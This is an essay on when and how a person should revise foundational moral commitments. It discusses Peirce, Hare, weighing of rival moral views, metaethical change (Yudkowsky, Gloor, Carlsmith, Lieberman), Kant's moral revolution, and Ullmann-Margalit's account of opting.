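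Peirce defined full belief as willingness to act on a proposition in a vital crisis, and he said scientists need no such beliefs. They put propositions on a list of premises for further work, risk nothing on them, and should be glad to drop any that experience goes against. He thought philosophers should study ethics in the same spirit, and that their subject was still in its infancy, since they could agree on hardly a single principle. They could question anything in their studies, but he thought it would be unwise for a man to change his moral code hastily because of a philosophical argument, for example by committing incest. Peirce held that sexual rules sum up the experience of the whole human race, and that an individual should obey them rather than his own reasoning, even though they might in theory be mistaken. Philosophy could influence conduct only with "secular slowness", meaning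 over ages.

Separating theory from practice might also protect inquiry. In *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, Hookway gives the example of a microbiologist who invests his life savings in a business based on his own discoveries, and so acquires an interest in their being true. Hookway thinks the danger to science is small, because other researchers can check the work as long as they have not all invested too. A person reviewing her own moral principles has fewer independent checks. If she gave up a career for a principle, she has a strong motive to find it correct.

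In *Peirce on vital matters and the scientific method*, Gava reads the lecture fairly modestly. He argues that Peirce advises against starting a scientific inquiry when the stakes are high, the person is unsure what to believe, and she must act soon. Instinct is more reliable in such cases because generations of experience have already corrected it, while inquiry needs time to work well. But instinct corrects itself too slowly and remains too vague to replace inquiry in the long run. This reading explains why Peirce was happy for people to reason about everyday business, where mistakes do little harm.

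Read this way, the advice is sensible but applies to few changes in foundational commitments. A utilitarian wondering whether to give up his theory faces high stakes and uncertainty, but he seldom has a deadline. Peirce's own example, incest, doesn't involve a deadline either. He may have meant to rule out only hasty changes, in which case a person could still revise her moral code after years of thought. But if he meant that she should leave such changes to the slow development of human sentiment, she could hardly complete a revision in her lifetime.

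Atkins lists several objections to trusting traditional sentiment. It can preserve prejudice, and Peirce himself opposed women's suffrage and universal male suffrage. Sentiments may also conflict, be too coarse to settle a question, or not exist on the subject. Peirce acknowledges part of the problem in *Vitally Important Truths*, which belongs to an alternative draft of the lecture. He admits there that the conservative might have been born a Brahmin with a traditional sentiment in favour of suttee, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. He calls this "a reflection that tempts him to become a radical", but concludes that on the whole the conservative is wiser to revere his deepest sentiments.

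Atkins thinks Peirce's later work can meet these worries because it relies more on instinct and less on sentiments instilled by tradition. This change would help only if people could tell instincts from instilled sentiments, and a sentiment held since childhood may feel instinctive wherever it came from. A custom's long survival is also weak evidence in its favour when the people it harms most do not live to object, as with suttee. Peirce's policy protects people from clever bad arguments, but it does very little to protect those whom existing sentiments already harm.

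### Hare's two levels

Hare wanted people to be able to correct their everyday principles without rethinking them each time they act. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as not lying and keeping promises. At the critical level, they work out which principle should apply to a particular case, described in as much detail as they like. Their judgment must not depend on who the individuals are, so they must accept it for every exactly similar case, including imaginary ones in which they are in someone else's position. Hare argues that nobody could accept a judgment on these terms unless it was best overall for everyone involved, so critical thinking would reach the same conclusions as act-utilitarianism.

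People need simple principles because they can't learn very complicated ones, and because a principle that fits only one situation is no use in the next. Hare compares a person without settled principles to a driver who has forgotten how to drive and must keep deciding afresh how to use the wheel and the brake. People under stress also tend to bias their critical thinking in their own favour. Someone in trouble can easily persuade herself that a lie would help her greatly and hardly harm anyone else, when an impartial look would show that it does more harm than good.

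The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes two measures of a moral principle. Its observance utility is the good that comes from acting on it, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes from intending to act on it. A principle that permitted adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might have higher observance utility than a plain prohibition. But its acceptance utility might be lower, since a would-be seducer can persuade himself that almost any marriage is breaking up.

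Hare's clearest advice is to start thinking critically when principles conflict. Suppose a man has promised his children a picnic, and a lifelong friend arrives from Australia for a single afternoon. His upbringing gave him both the principle about promises and the principle about friends, so he can't rely on it to decide between them. Hare adds that a person can ask whether a principle fits in any case, even one without a conflict, and that it is "mere intellectual sloth" to pretend otherwise. But critical thinking takes time and calm, so it is best done before or after the event, and a person who has to act in a hurry should usually rely on her principles.

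Breaking a principle once need not weaken it. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage, because the East German police would pressure her to reveal what her escaped father had been doing. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he is quite sure that he ought to lie. He still feels guilty about lying, and thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. He therefore objects to calling everyday principles "rules of thumb", which navigators and engineers use to save time and break without feeling guilty.

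Williams and J. L. Mackie objected that one mind can't hold both ways of thinking. In Williams's version, a disposition such as honesty is a way of seeing a situation. When the doctor sees a frightened patient as someone she must not betray, she can't at the same time see her honesty as only a device for satisfying as many preferences as possible. Hare answered that a commander in battle can keep in mind tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the general principles of war he has learnt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this convincing for rules of thumb, which the commander follows only as long as they help him win. But Hare had insisted that moral principles are more than rules of thumb, so the comparison doesn't address what puzzled Williams and Mackie.

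Hare has a partial answer, because the doctor doesn't have to think at both levels at once. She can do her critical thinking on a free Sunday, but on Monday she will remember what she concluded. If she decided that honesty matters only for its results, she may recall this at midnight, when a lie looks harmless. She may also recall how easily tired people skew such calculations to suit themselves. That is a good reason to keep to the rule, much as Bratman's two-tier test can justify keeping to a habit. Neither side can settle by argument which memory will influence her more, because that is a question about psychology.

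People can also easily misuse a conflict of principles as an excuse to think again. A doctor who dreads a painful conversation can describe her wish to avoid it as a duty of kindness. That duty then conflicts with honesty, so Hare's view allows her to start calculating while she dreads the conversation, which is a particularly bad time to do it.

Besides, Hare leaves less open to revision than he seems to. People can revise their everyday principles, but he derives the critical level of moral thinking from the logic of moral words and says that it relies on no intuitions except linguistic ones. His method may help a utilitarian who wonders whether his rule about promises is too strict, but not one who has begun to doubt utilitarianism, because it would always give a utilitarian answer.

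### Weighing rival moral views

Descartes, Peirce and Hare would all advise a person to keep acting as she usually does while she has only a few doubts about it. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty often think this ignores useful information. They advise her to assign a probability to each rival moral view and to consider what would be at stake if each were true.

Suppose some of the doctor's patients ask her not to tell them bad news. On view A, patients should decide for themselves, so withholding the news is better than telling them, by 1 unit. On view B, withholding it is deceit whatever the patient has asked for, and is worse than telling them, by 10 units. If p is her confidence in A and she gives the rest to B, the expected value of withholding the news is

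p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

At 95 per cent confidence in A, this comes to +0.45, so she should withhold the news. At 80 per cent it comes to −1.2, so she should tell, even though she still thinks A is four times as likely as B. She should tell whenever her confidence in A is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

A gradual change in belief can therefore change conduct abruptly. If her confidence in A fell from 95 per cent by one point a year, she might hardly notice, but in the fifth year she would have to start telling patients what they had begged not to hear. If it then wavered between 90 and 92 per cent, she would have to keep switching, and each switch would bring an expected gain of only about 0.1 units per patient.

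She could avoid this by changing her practice only when the alternative is better by more than, say, 0.5 units. She would then stop withholding news if her confidence in A fell below about 86 per cent, and start again only if it rose above about 95 per cent. Between those levels she would keep her current practice, at an expected loss of at most 0.5 units per patient. This threshold gives a definite meaning to Descartes's advice not to change direction for slight reasons.

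The main advantage of weighing views is that doubts can affect what people do before they are strong enough to change anyone's mind. Suppose the planter was 95 per cent sure that slavery was permissible, and valued keeping his slaves at +1 if he was right and −1,000 if he was wrong. The expected value of keeping them was about −49, so he should have freed them at once. Descartes's first maxim would have let him keep them. But the planter would have chosen the numbers himself. He could have given the abolitionists' view no chance of being right, or claimed that abolition would be an even greater disaster.

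An improbable view can also have too much influence if the stakes would be extremely high were it true. If view B put the harm of withholding news at 1,000,000 units instead of 10, the doctor could respect her patients' requests only if she were more than 99.9999 per cent sure of A.

A more basic objection is that values on different moral theories may not be comparable. View A may imply that withholding news is better than sharing it, and how large that difference is relative to differences between other acts. But nothing in A seems to determine how large its unit of value is compared with B's. Doubling all of B's numbers would not change B's ranking of acts or the relative sizes of the differences between them, yet it could change what the doctor should do. The table gives the expected value of withholding news under three ways of comparing the units.

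| Confidence in A | Units the same size | B's units twice as large | Both views given equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +0.89 | +0.79 | +0.98 |
| 95% | +0.45 | −0.05 | +0.90 |
| 90% | −0.10 | −1.10 | +0.80 |
| 80% | −1.20 | −3.20 | +0.60 |

The last column uses the philosopher Ted Lockhart's proposal to rescale the theories so that the best and worst options in a given choice are equally far apart under every theory. This treats the theories evenly, but with two acts and two views, the doctor would always follow the likelier view, regardless of the stakes. Later versions equalize the spread of each theory's values over a much wider range of options, so this choice could still matter more than most under View B.

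Andrew Sepielli suggested looking for comparisons that both theories accept. If A and B agree on how bad it is to leave a patient in pain, the doctor can measure the other wrongs against that. This seems a natural way to compare two views that differ on one point. It becomes unreliable if the theories agree on several things and each point of agreement gives a different rate for converting one theory's values into the other's. Foundational theories may also have little in common.

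Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman argue that a person should act on the theory she has most confidence in, which avoids comparisons altogether. This rule gives her steady guidance until she becomes more confident in another theory, but it would have let the planter ignore his doubts. Its guidance also depends on how she counts theories. If she gave 40 per cent of her confidence to A and 30 per cent to each of two versions of B, she would follow A even though she thought it was probably false.

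A person can sometimes decide without knowing the exact exchange rate. The planter's conclusion would stand unless the units of the view condemning slavery were less than about a fiftieth the size of the other view's, so he would have needed a strong reason to dismiss that conclusion. The doctor's decision at 95 per cent confidence would reverse if B's units were only 1.9 times as large as A's. Because this result is so fragile, she would do better to keep to the practice her patients already expect while she thinks further about A and B.

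## Whether a change of metaethics should change conduct

Weighing rival moral views helps a person who is unsure which acts are right, but the doctor who has lost her faith may have no such doubt. She still thinks she should tell patients the truth. She used to think that lying was wrong because God forbids it, and now she needs another explanation or has to manage without one. Philosophers disagree about whether she should treat her patients any differently in the meantime.

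### A line of retreat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, argued in 2008 that a person who changes her metaethics should not change her conduct. In *Changing Your Metaethics*, he says that many people will have to change their account of morality at some point to make philosophical progress. In his experience, they hardly ever manage it while they feel that everything they value depends on the old account. So he advises them to prepare a "line of retreat", a way of giving up their account of morality without giving up morality.

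Before arguing about whether God exists, Yudkowsky would point out to a believer that obeying God was always her own decision, and that she could be good even if no God had told her to be. He thinks the same reply works for almost any other supposed source of morality. Someone who sees a child on a railway track can drag the child off whatever her theory of obligation implies, and if the theory required her to kill people, she would have no reason to follow it.

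Yudkowsky also prepares retreats from two other fears. One is that if human brains compute morality, then whatever people think is right must be right. He compares a calculator that works out 2 + 3 with one that works out what it would display if someone typed in 2 + 3. Only the second calculation is about the calculator. Similarly, the doctor uses her brain to work out whether a patient needs to know his prognosis, but her question is about the patient. The other fear is that using moral convictions to examine morality is circular. Yudkowsky replies that nobody can examine morality from outside their own mind, so people should use all their convictions when they examine it.

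The argument depends on a person wanting to save the child before she has any theory of why she should. Most people do, but some people take on other duties only because of a theory. The example also helps Yudkowsky because every serious account of morality supports saving the child. Those accounts conflict over what to tell a dying man who begs not to know his prognosis, and "do it anyway" doesn't help a doctor who is unsure what to do.

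A more serious assumption is that the will she holds in place is decent. The South Carolina planter could also have prepared a line of retreat, by deciding that if the Bible turned out not to sanction slavery, he would keep his slaves anyway. But Yudkowsky does not want to protect every conviction from a change of theory. The readers he hopes to reach include people who think love is a delusion because real morality means maximizing their genetic fitness, and people who think unreturned kindness is evil because morality comes only from selfishness. Their theories have already distorted their values, and he plainly hopes they will live differently once they give those theories up. His advice is therefore best taken to mean that people who lose a theory should give up the convictions that came only from it, but keep a firm conviction such as one about a child on a track.

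### Changes that should reach conduct

The doctor may have lost a source of evidence about right and wrong, as well as any religious duties that rested only on God's command. Suppose she thought a small lie to a dying woman would do no harm, but told the truth because she trusted God to know better. Her account of what made acts wrong was also her way of finding out which acts were wrong. Without it, she has only her own judgment, and she might reasonably tell the lie.

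A change from realism to error theory goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) states the realist view that moral claims purport to report facts. Error theorists accept this but deny that any of these claims are true, so they think "lying to patients is wrong" is false in the way that "this woman is a witch" is false. A doctor who became an error theorist could not consistently keep any of her beliefs about what is wrong.

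Other kinds of anti-realism would let the doctor keep more of her moral commitments. Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. Wright (1995) explains in *Truth in Ethics* that expressivists accuse realists and error theorists of making the same mistake about what moral language is for. If the doctor became an expressivist, she could still sincerely say that it is wrong to lie to patients.

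Even error theory gives a doctor no reason to start lying to her patients. If nothing is morally wrong, then lying isn't wrong, but she also has no duty to spare her patients distress. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky compares the values people hope to find in the world to little tags hanging off events. He thinks people who despair at finding no tags are confusing a missing tag with a tag that reads zero.

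But the doctor would still lose something. She may go on caring about her patients, but on nights when she doesn't care much, she used to be able to tell herself that they were entitled to the truth anyway. Nor could she sincerely tell a colleague who lied that he had done wrong. (The philosopher Joel Marks, who stopped believing in morality, had to face this problem in earnest.)

Some realists expect that losing their realism would change them a great deal. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports that his realist friends often say they would care much less about consistency, and less about helping others, if they became anti-realists. He discusses three claims that seem true but conflict:

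- It is impermissible to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

One of these friends takes the conflict very seriously because he thinks one of the claims must be false. He said he wouldn't take it seriously if he were an anti-realist, and Carlsmith assumes he would then just buy the suit.

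These are only people's predictions about themselves, and they leave out a reason for consistency that does not depend on moral facts. Carlsmith, who is an anti-realist, illustrates it with a puzzle about populations. Using invented numbers, suppose ten people live in world A, each with a welfare of 100. In world B, the same ten have 101 each, and another 990 people have lives barely worth living, at 1 each. B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth having. In world C, all 1,000 people have 3 each. C seems better than B, because it is more equal and has a higher total (3,000 instead of 2,000). But most people would choose A over C.

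Someone who claims to have all three preferences, and also claims that her preferences are never circular, is mistaken about herself whether or not moral facts exist. If she gave up moral realism, she might care less about the mistake. Carlsmith's friend could buy the suit and admit, without contradicting himself, that he treats near and distant children differently.

### Does commitment depend on realism?

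Marcel Lieberman argues for a much closer connection between metaethics and conduct in his dissertation, *The Conditions and Possibility of Commitment* (1997). He focuses on commitments to projects, ideals and principles rather than promises. These commitments last over time, guide action and shape how people understand themselves. Lieberman claims they could not do this, and above all shape self-understanding, unless people believed their commitments had objective merit. Because he thinks such beliefs make sense only if realism is true, he concludes that nobody can consistently reject realism and keep these commitments.

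If he is right, the doctor cannot follow Yudkowsky's advice unless her new account of morality is also realist. His claim is somewhat plausible, and *The Many Moral Realisms* describes two similar views. David Wiggins argued that people can see their lives as meaningful only if they think their ends have some value beyond having been adopted, and Mark Platts held that many desires disappear when people stop believing that what they want is independently desirable. If the doctor thinks her only reason to be honest is that she once chose honesty, she may well wonder at midnight why she shouldn't choose something else.

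Even if Lieberman's argument succeeded, it would show only that committed people have to believe in moral facts. The facts might still not exist, just as a patient might need to believe in a treatment to keep going even though the treatment does nothing. Lieberman partly allows for this, since he calls his argument for realism indirect and accepts that a person can reject realism if she is willing to give up commitment.

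The obvious objection is that many anti-realists seem to be committed to things. *Rorty and Gibbard Revisited*, the conclusion of Lieberman's book, names Richard Rorty and Allan Gibbard as his main targets because both claimed to explain phenomena such as solidarity without any realist beliefs. Lieberman could reply that committed anti-realists are realists without noticing it. This reply is worth taking seriously, since Carlsmith mentions the suspicion that some anti-realists never fully give up realism. *Realism and Rationality* makes a related complaint about the online "rationalist" community, many of whose members call themselves anti-realists but have other interests and positions that it finds hard to reconcile with that label. But if Lieberman treated every lasting commitment as proof of hidden realism, no evidence could count against his view.

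Another possible objection is that people can differ in what they value without anyone being mistaken. Kirwin discusses this idea, first for ice cream flavours and then for more serious values. For example, a violinist can devote her life to music without thinking that a potter has made a mistake or that everyone should share her commitment. This does not refute Lieberman, because the violinist may still believe that music and pottery are both objectively worth doing.

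A better objection is that Lieberman demands more independence than commitment needs. To resist lying at midnight, the doctor has to think that honesty matters for some reason besides her having chosen it. It would be enough for her to think that the patient wants to know and is relying on her. That reason isn't independent of everyone's attitudes, since it depends on the patient's, but it doesn't disappear when she is tired. A realist might ask why his reliance matters, and at some point both she and the realist would run out of answers.

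Realist beliefs may also strengthen commitment less than Lieberman supposes. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, argues that even if people know many mind-independent moral facts, knowing what they ought to do does not settle what to do. A doctor who was certain that she ought to be honest would still have to decide to be honest. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* denies that realism gives morality a firm foundation and calls it a moral mistake to think that it does.

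Lieberman may still be right about some people. A person who has always followed her principles by thinking of them as facts could stop following them when she no longer thinks this, even if other people would continue to follow theirs. Whether this happens is a psychological question, and experiments that expose people to moral relativism provide a little evidence about it.

### Correcting an error or changing a goal

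Realism also affects how people can understand what they are doing when they revise a moral view. If there are moral facts, a doctor who abandons a rule may be correcting an error, though she may also be introducing one. It is harder for an anti-realist to say what the doctor could be right or wrong about. If her own values set the standard, then when they change she seems merely to want something different, like someone who switches from tea to coffee.

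This affects how willing the doctor should be to change. People have reason to welcome correction of their errors but to resist a mere change of goals, which would make them act worse by their present standards. If she cares about honesty and foresees that a year at another hospital would make her indifferent to it, she should stay away, unless becoming indifferent would correct an error.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky suggests that when a person uses the word "right", it stands for a huge computation that covers such things as whether everyone survived and whether people control their own lives. The computation also includes the moral arguments that would sway her if she heard them. On his view, her present values therefore approximate the ones she would hold after hearing every argument, provided that the arguments would lead her to a definite set of values. When one of these arguments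 changes her mind, she gets closer to what she already meant by "right".

Lukas Gloor develops a similar idea in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last of nine essays on moral anti-realism. He says a person can be right or wrong about her "idealized values", the ones she would hold if she were "perfectly wise and informed". He makes this more definite by imagining a reflection procedure, which consists of an environment for thinking and a strategy for using it. His favourite environment is somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser and virtual reality in which copies of the person can live other lives. The doctor could find out what she would think about honesty if she had trained among doctors who hid bad news, or spend a simulated year as a patient whom everyone deceived. Her idealized values would be the ones she finally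 settled on, and a revision today would be a correction if it brought her closer to them.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people cannot forever try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions. Some mistakes are easy to explain in Gloor's way. A man who wants his puppy to be happy would stop wanting this if he learned that it was an unconscious robot. But most moral revisions are less simple. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learned beforehand that it would have this effect on her might regard it as brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include reading it.

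An anti-realist cannot answer that the right procedure is the one that leads to the moral truth. Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each:

- Giving the person full information does not tell her how to resolve conflicts among her values, and her conclusions might depend on the order in which she learned things.
- Her present attitudes towards reflection may conflict with one another. Relying on them would also make them the only attitudes she could not be mistaken about.
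- Relying on the attitudes she would have after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting procedure to find out which voting procedure is best.

It doesn't help to look for a procedure that she would approve of afterwards, because a thoroughly brainwashed person approves of her brainwashing.

Anti-realists can still call some changes corrections. Carlsmith points out that the many people someone might become through reflection could disagree about a lot but still agree on some things. If none of them would want to torture cats, then torturing cats would be a mistake for that person. Likewise, if every plausible version of the doctor would reject the belief that women can't cope with bad news, she corrects an error by dropping it. But those versions may disagree about how to treat the man who begs not to know, and then there may be nothing for her to be right or wrong about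 until she decides.

### When to settle a conviction

Gloor agrees that people partly create their idealized values, and argues from this that there is no ideal time for everyone to settle their moral convictions. A conviction, in his sense, is an opinion that a person guards against drift. A conservative strategy guards many opinions from the start, while an open-minded one involves learning as much as possible first. Nobody can stay completely open-minded forever, because reflection has to produce an answer eventually. For a realist, the time to settle is when she can see the correct answer.

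If there is no such answer for her to find, Gloor sees two reasons why further openness is not always better. First, setting up the reflection already requires judgment. She would have to decide whom to take to the mansion, what to read first, and whether to let technology alter her emotions. If she can be trusted with those decisions, she may be equally able to settle some moral questions now. Second, long reflection has its own dangers. She might lose centuries to simulated pleasures, or come across an argument that persuades people only because of a quirk of the human mind.

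Gloor compares moral outlooks to mountains. A person looking into fog can't tell whether it hides one mountain or several, so she has good reason to keep looking. If the fog clears and she sees several, she may already have one she wants to climb. She would lose something by giving it up to search again, and she need not be troubled that other people prefer a different one, just as a marathon runner can know that sprinters are equally fit without wanting to train like them.

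He also distinguishes good reasons from bad ones for staying open and for settling early.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| To stay open | She has tried to form a view and is still unsure; or she suspects that her picture of the options is incomplete or confused | Other people's basic intuitions differ from hers; she assumes that nothing matters if realism is false; or she has never practised forming views and thinks it is always too early |
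| To settle early | She can't help being convinced and could describe rival views as their supporters would; or she fears that reflection would make her drift from views too important to risk | She thinks anti-realism means that she can't be wrong; or she thinks a rational person must have fully specified goals |

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that he was too confused about matters such as consciousness to form moral convictions safely. He also asked what could stop him from changing his mind when he next heard a persuasive argument, other than refusing to listen. Gloor replied that a conviction can still change. Having one means little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and being especially concerned not to change it for bad reasons. People will sometimes wrongly predict that they won't change their minds, but someone who does so too often is overconfident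 in her convictions.

That reply suggests a way to tell whether a person changes her convictions too often. Suppose she has twenty unrelated convictions and is 95 per cent sure of keeping each for the next ten years. She should expect to give up about one. If she gives up six, she probably settled several too early, whatever she thinks of the views that replaced them.

Gloor's last reason for settling early is more troubling, because the planter could have used it to say that his views were too important to expose to a year in Boston. Gloor hopes that people will subordinate their moral views to an ethic of respect and cooperation, which might have restrained the planter if it had extended to the people he enslaved. But then respect, rather than idealized values, would be protecting them.

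### Getting it right without moral facts

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith concedes that anti-realists have more trouble than realists explaining what it means to get a moral question right. When people look back at someone who shrugged off a concentration camp, they think he failed to see something, and appealing to what he would have wanted on reflection does not seem enough to explain that failure. Carlsmith expects that anti-realists can find a good explanation, partly because he is sure that stabbing a pencil into his own eye would be a mistake whether or not realism is true. He does not defend an explanation in the essay, but he describes how people can take responsibility for their values without supposing that there are moral facts.

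Carlsmith imagines someone eating pork chops who is horrified to hear about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate. She remembers that farms keep pigs in much the same way, but feels little for the pigs. On further thought, she realizes that her sympathy extends only to the animals her culture favours. A realist would call this a bias. Carlsmith thinks an anti-realist should be slower to do so, because all our concerns have causes, including the ones we want to keep.

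She can "look again". She might sit beside a pig in its crate and ask what upset her about the dog's situation. If it was the suffering, she may come to see her indifference to pigs as a kind of blindness. Even if she never feels much for them, she can stop eating pork because they suffer. Carlsmith says it will then have been true all along that something in her cared about their suffering. On his view, people's choices partly determine what they value.

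This makes revision a mixture of discovery and decision. The diner begins with something she already cared about and comes to understand better what she is doing, so her change of goals is not arbitrary. But another diner might sit beside the same pig, see everything she saw, and go back to his dinner. On Carlsmith's account, she has plenty of reason to oppose him but no clear way to show him that he has made an error. Carlsmith admits that looking again, particularly at moral questions, pulls him towards realism.

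Carlsmith does not think that a person's idealized self can settle the matter either. In his earlier essay, he mentions a friend who was distressed by the thought that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that led to it. This means that moving towards one's idealized values is not always a correction.

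### What can stay the same

The doctor doesn't need a new theory before her next ward round. Her rule against deceit has support that doesn't come from God, because most patients want to know the truth and rely on her to tell them. None of the accounts she is likely to adopt would give her a general reason to lie. The rule also doesn't wrong most of the people it affects, so she doesn't wrong them by keeping it while she thinks. Only its strictness in cases like that of the man who begs not to know may have depended on God's command, and she should reconsider that part.

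The planter's case is different. Suppose he had defended slavery with a theory that only people under a certain covenant with God had moral claims, and then gave up the theory. He would be wrong to treat this as an academic matter, since his conduct depended on the theory and other people were suffering as a result.

A change in a person's metaethics may affect how often she should reopen moral questions, even if it doesn't change how she treats other people. If realism is true, she has some reason to suspect a mistake when equally thoughtful people disagree with her. On Gloor's kind of anti-realism, their disagreement need not weaken her conviction. A realist who came to agree with Gloor could therefore reasonably become less willing to reconsider her principles, and someone who gave up his view for realism should become more willing.

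Metaethical changes that leave conduct alone need not be rare. The best interval between reviews is T = √(2c/(rL)), where c is the expected loss from each review, r is the rate at which errors arise, and L is the yearly loss from each error. Suppose that each time the doctor reviews her metaethics, she loses only 0.1 from the thinking itself but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly losing a moral commitment worth 20, so c is 1.1. If errors again arise once a century (r = 0.01) and each causes a loss of 1 a year (L = 1), the best interval is about 15 years. If a line of retreat reduced the chance of losing the commitment to 0.5 per cent, c would fall to 0.2 and the best interval to about 6 years.

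But the same line of retreat would protect her conduct from any mistakes in the theory she already has. If that lowered L to 0.1, the best interval would rise again, to 20 years. Her total expected loss would be about 0.02 a year, compared with 0.15 without a line of retreat. Reviewing every five years would raise it only to about 0.04. She could think about the nature of morality more or less when she liked, but she would have little practical reason to do it often.

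A change in metaethics that would alter someone's conduct deserves as much caution as a change in the first-order principles it would remove. How quickly the person should act on it depends on what the new theory implies. If a planter's new theory implies that he is wronging the people he enslaves, he has reason to free them today. A doctor who becomes an error theorist has no such reason to hurry, because on her new view it cannot be wrong to keep telling patients the truth while she considers whether the theory is correct.

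## Foundational moral change as a major event

Immanuel Kant thought that a person's most important moral change could not happen by degrees. Practice can gradually improve her conduct, but he called that only a change of mores. To become morally good, she needs "a revolution in the disposition of the human being", a phrase from Kant's *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that González (2017) quotes in *The Pending Revolution*. If he was right, such a change is an event with a before and an after, and a person has reason to treat it as one.

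### Kant's revolution

Kant held that the moral law and self-love both motivate everyone, and that nobody can get rid of either. A person's character therefore depends on which she puts first. A good person acts on self-love only when it doesn't conflict with her duty, while a bad person acts on it even when it does. Kant saw no position in between, because he thought the moral law has authority over every case, and someone who obeys it except when obedience is too unpleasant has already denied that authority.

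Suppose the doctor tells a soothing lie every week, then works hard to cut this to one a year. Her patients are much better off, but on Kant's view she still lives by the rule that she may lie when a conversation is frightening enough. To change that rule, she has to drop the exception altogether, which she can't do by gradually telling fewer lies.

Most people would say they are neither good nor evil in this sense. Kant himself describes people who know what is right and fail to do it, and others who do it only with help from another motive. Berg (2022) argues in *Evil or Only Immature?* that such people have not yet acquired a stable character, so the doctor who lies once a year may be morally immature rather than evil.

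On Kant's account, acquiring a character takes a long time to arrive and then happens all at once. He wrote in his *Anthropology* that it is like a rebirth and like a solemn promise to oneself, and that the person never forgets its beginning. Education and examples can't produce it gradually. It comes as an "explosion" when she is tired of being pulled about by instinct. He thought few people attempt it before thirty, and that even fewer have firmly established it before forty. Kuehn (2014), in *A Palingenesis and Its Consequences (1764–1769)*, quotes the passage while describing Kant's own fortieth birthday. (A palingenesis is a rebirth.)

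Yet Kant also says that a person becomes good only through "incessant laboring and becoming". He reconciles the two claims by asking for a revolution in how she thinks and a gradual reform of her feelings and inclinations. The doctor adopts her principle once, then spends the rest of her life bringing her fears and habits into line with it. Human beings can judge the strength of a principle only by how well it holds up against temptation over the years, so the change looks to them like endless striving, while God sees the principle itself and the striving as a single whole.

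One objection is that Kant puts the choice of a fundamental principle outside time. Gordon Michalson complains that nothing can then connect one moment of a moral life with the next. Daniel O'Connor adds that moral education could make no difference to this choice, since no earlier event can influence it.

In a 2023 defence of Kant, Conrad Damstra points out that "sudden" and "gradual" are both words about time, so a choice outside time is neither, and it can't compete with a slow improvement within time. He then focuses on the two stages a person can experience. She first commits herself to morality as a whole, then works to live up to that commitment. She needs the commitment because, as Kant says, someone who tackles her faults one at a time finds that one improvement fades while she is busy with the next. It also obliges her to stop making excuses. She can never be certain that she acted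 purely from duty, but she can often tell that she didn't, for instance when she knows she made a remark to hurt a colleague. This work also changes her feelings, since people who regularly help others tend to come to love them.

Damstra does not explain how a timeless choice is possible, and Kant said that nobody could. But the claim about experience can hold without one. If the doctor resolved one day never to deceive a patient, a soothing lie ten years later breaks that resolution, whereas if she had only been growing more honest over the years, the same lie is just a temporary lapse. The resolution works like one of Holton's, but over a whole life, and it gives her a fixed standard against which to notice drift.

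Kant's account of moral revolution gives only limited support for treating every change of moral theory as a major event. Kant thought people already recognize the moral law, so the revolution he describes changes what a person puts first, not what she thinks is right. A utilitarian could become a Kantian without undergoing this revolution, or undergo it and keep her opinions about charity. Kant also calls the decision that brings about the revolution unalterable, so someone who made it properly would not need a second one.

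A solemn promise can make a person firm in the wrong principles. Damstra notes that the definition in the *Anthropology* allows people to bind themselves to evil principles as well as good ones. The South Carolina planter, for example, might have had his own explosion at forty and vowed to defend his father's way of life.

### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes major changes without assuming they are improvements. She called making a "big" personal decision "opting". Such a decision transforms a person's core beliefs and values and is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse, and the person knows all this when she decides. Afterwards the option she rejected stays with her as a kind of shadow, and she measures how her life has gone against it. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII giving up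 his throne, and the Zionist pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become the new kind of Jew they admired.

She contrasts opting with converting and drifting. A convert, like someone who opts, knows that her life is changing, but she feels that she has no choice and typically looks back on her old life as wrong or wicked. A drifter makes a series of small decisions without ever seeing that they add up to a large one.

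| | Sees a real choice | Knows how much is at stake | How it might happen to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes | She considers a post at a hospital where everyone hides bad news, knowing that it would change her |
| Converting | No | Yes | After one patient's terror she finds that she can no longer believe in telling everyone the truth |
| Drifting | Yes | No | She softens one phrase, then another, for twenty years |

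The same outward act can fall into different categories. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that such a change of religion may be an ordinary decision or a case of opting, rather than a conversion in her sense.

Changes of moral belief will mostly be conversions, because people can't usually believe things by deciding to. A woman who reads a book against eating meat and finds its argument unanswerable doesn't choose to be convinced. But she did choose to read the book, and she still has to choose whether to eat meat. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press) gives the example of a trusted friend inviting you to an event that changed her life, perhaps a church service or a union meeting. You can decide whether to go, even if you can't decide what you will believe afterward.

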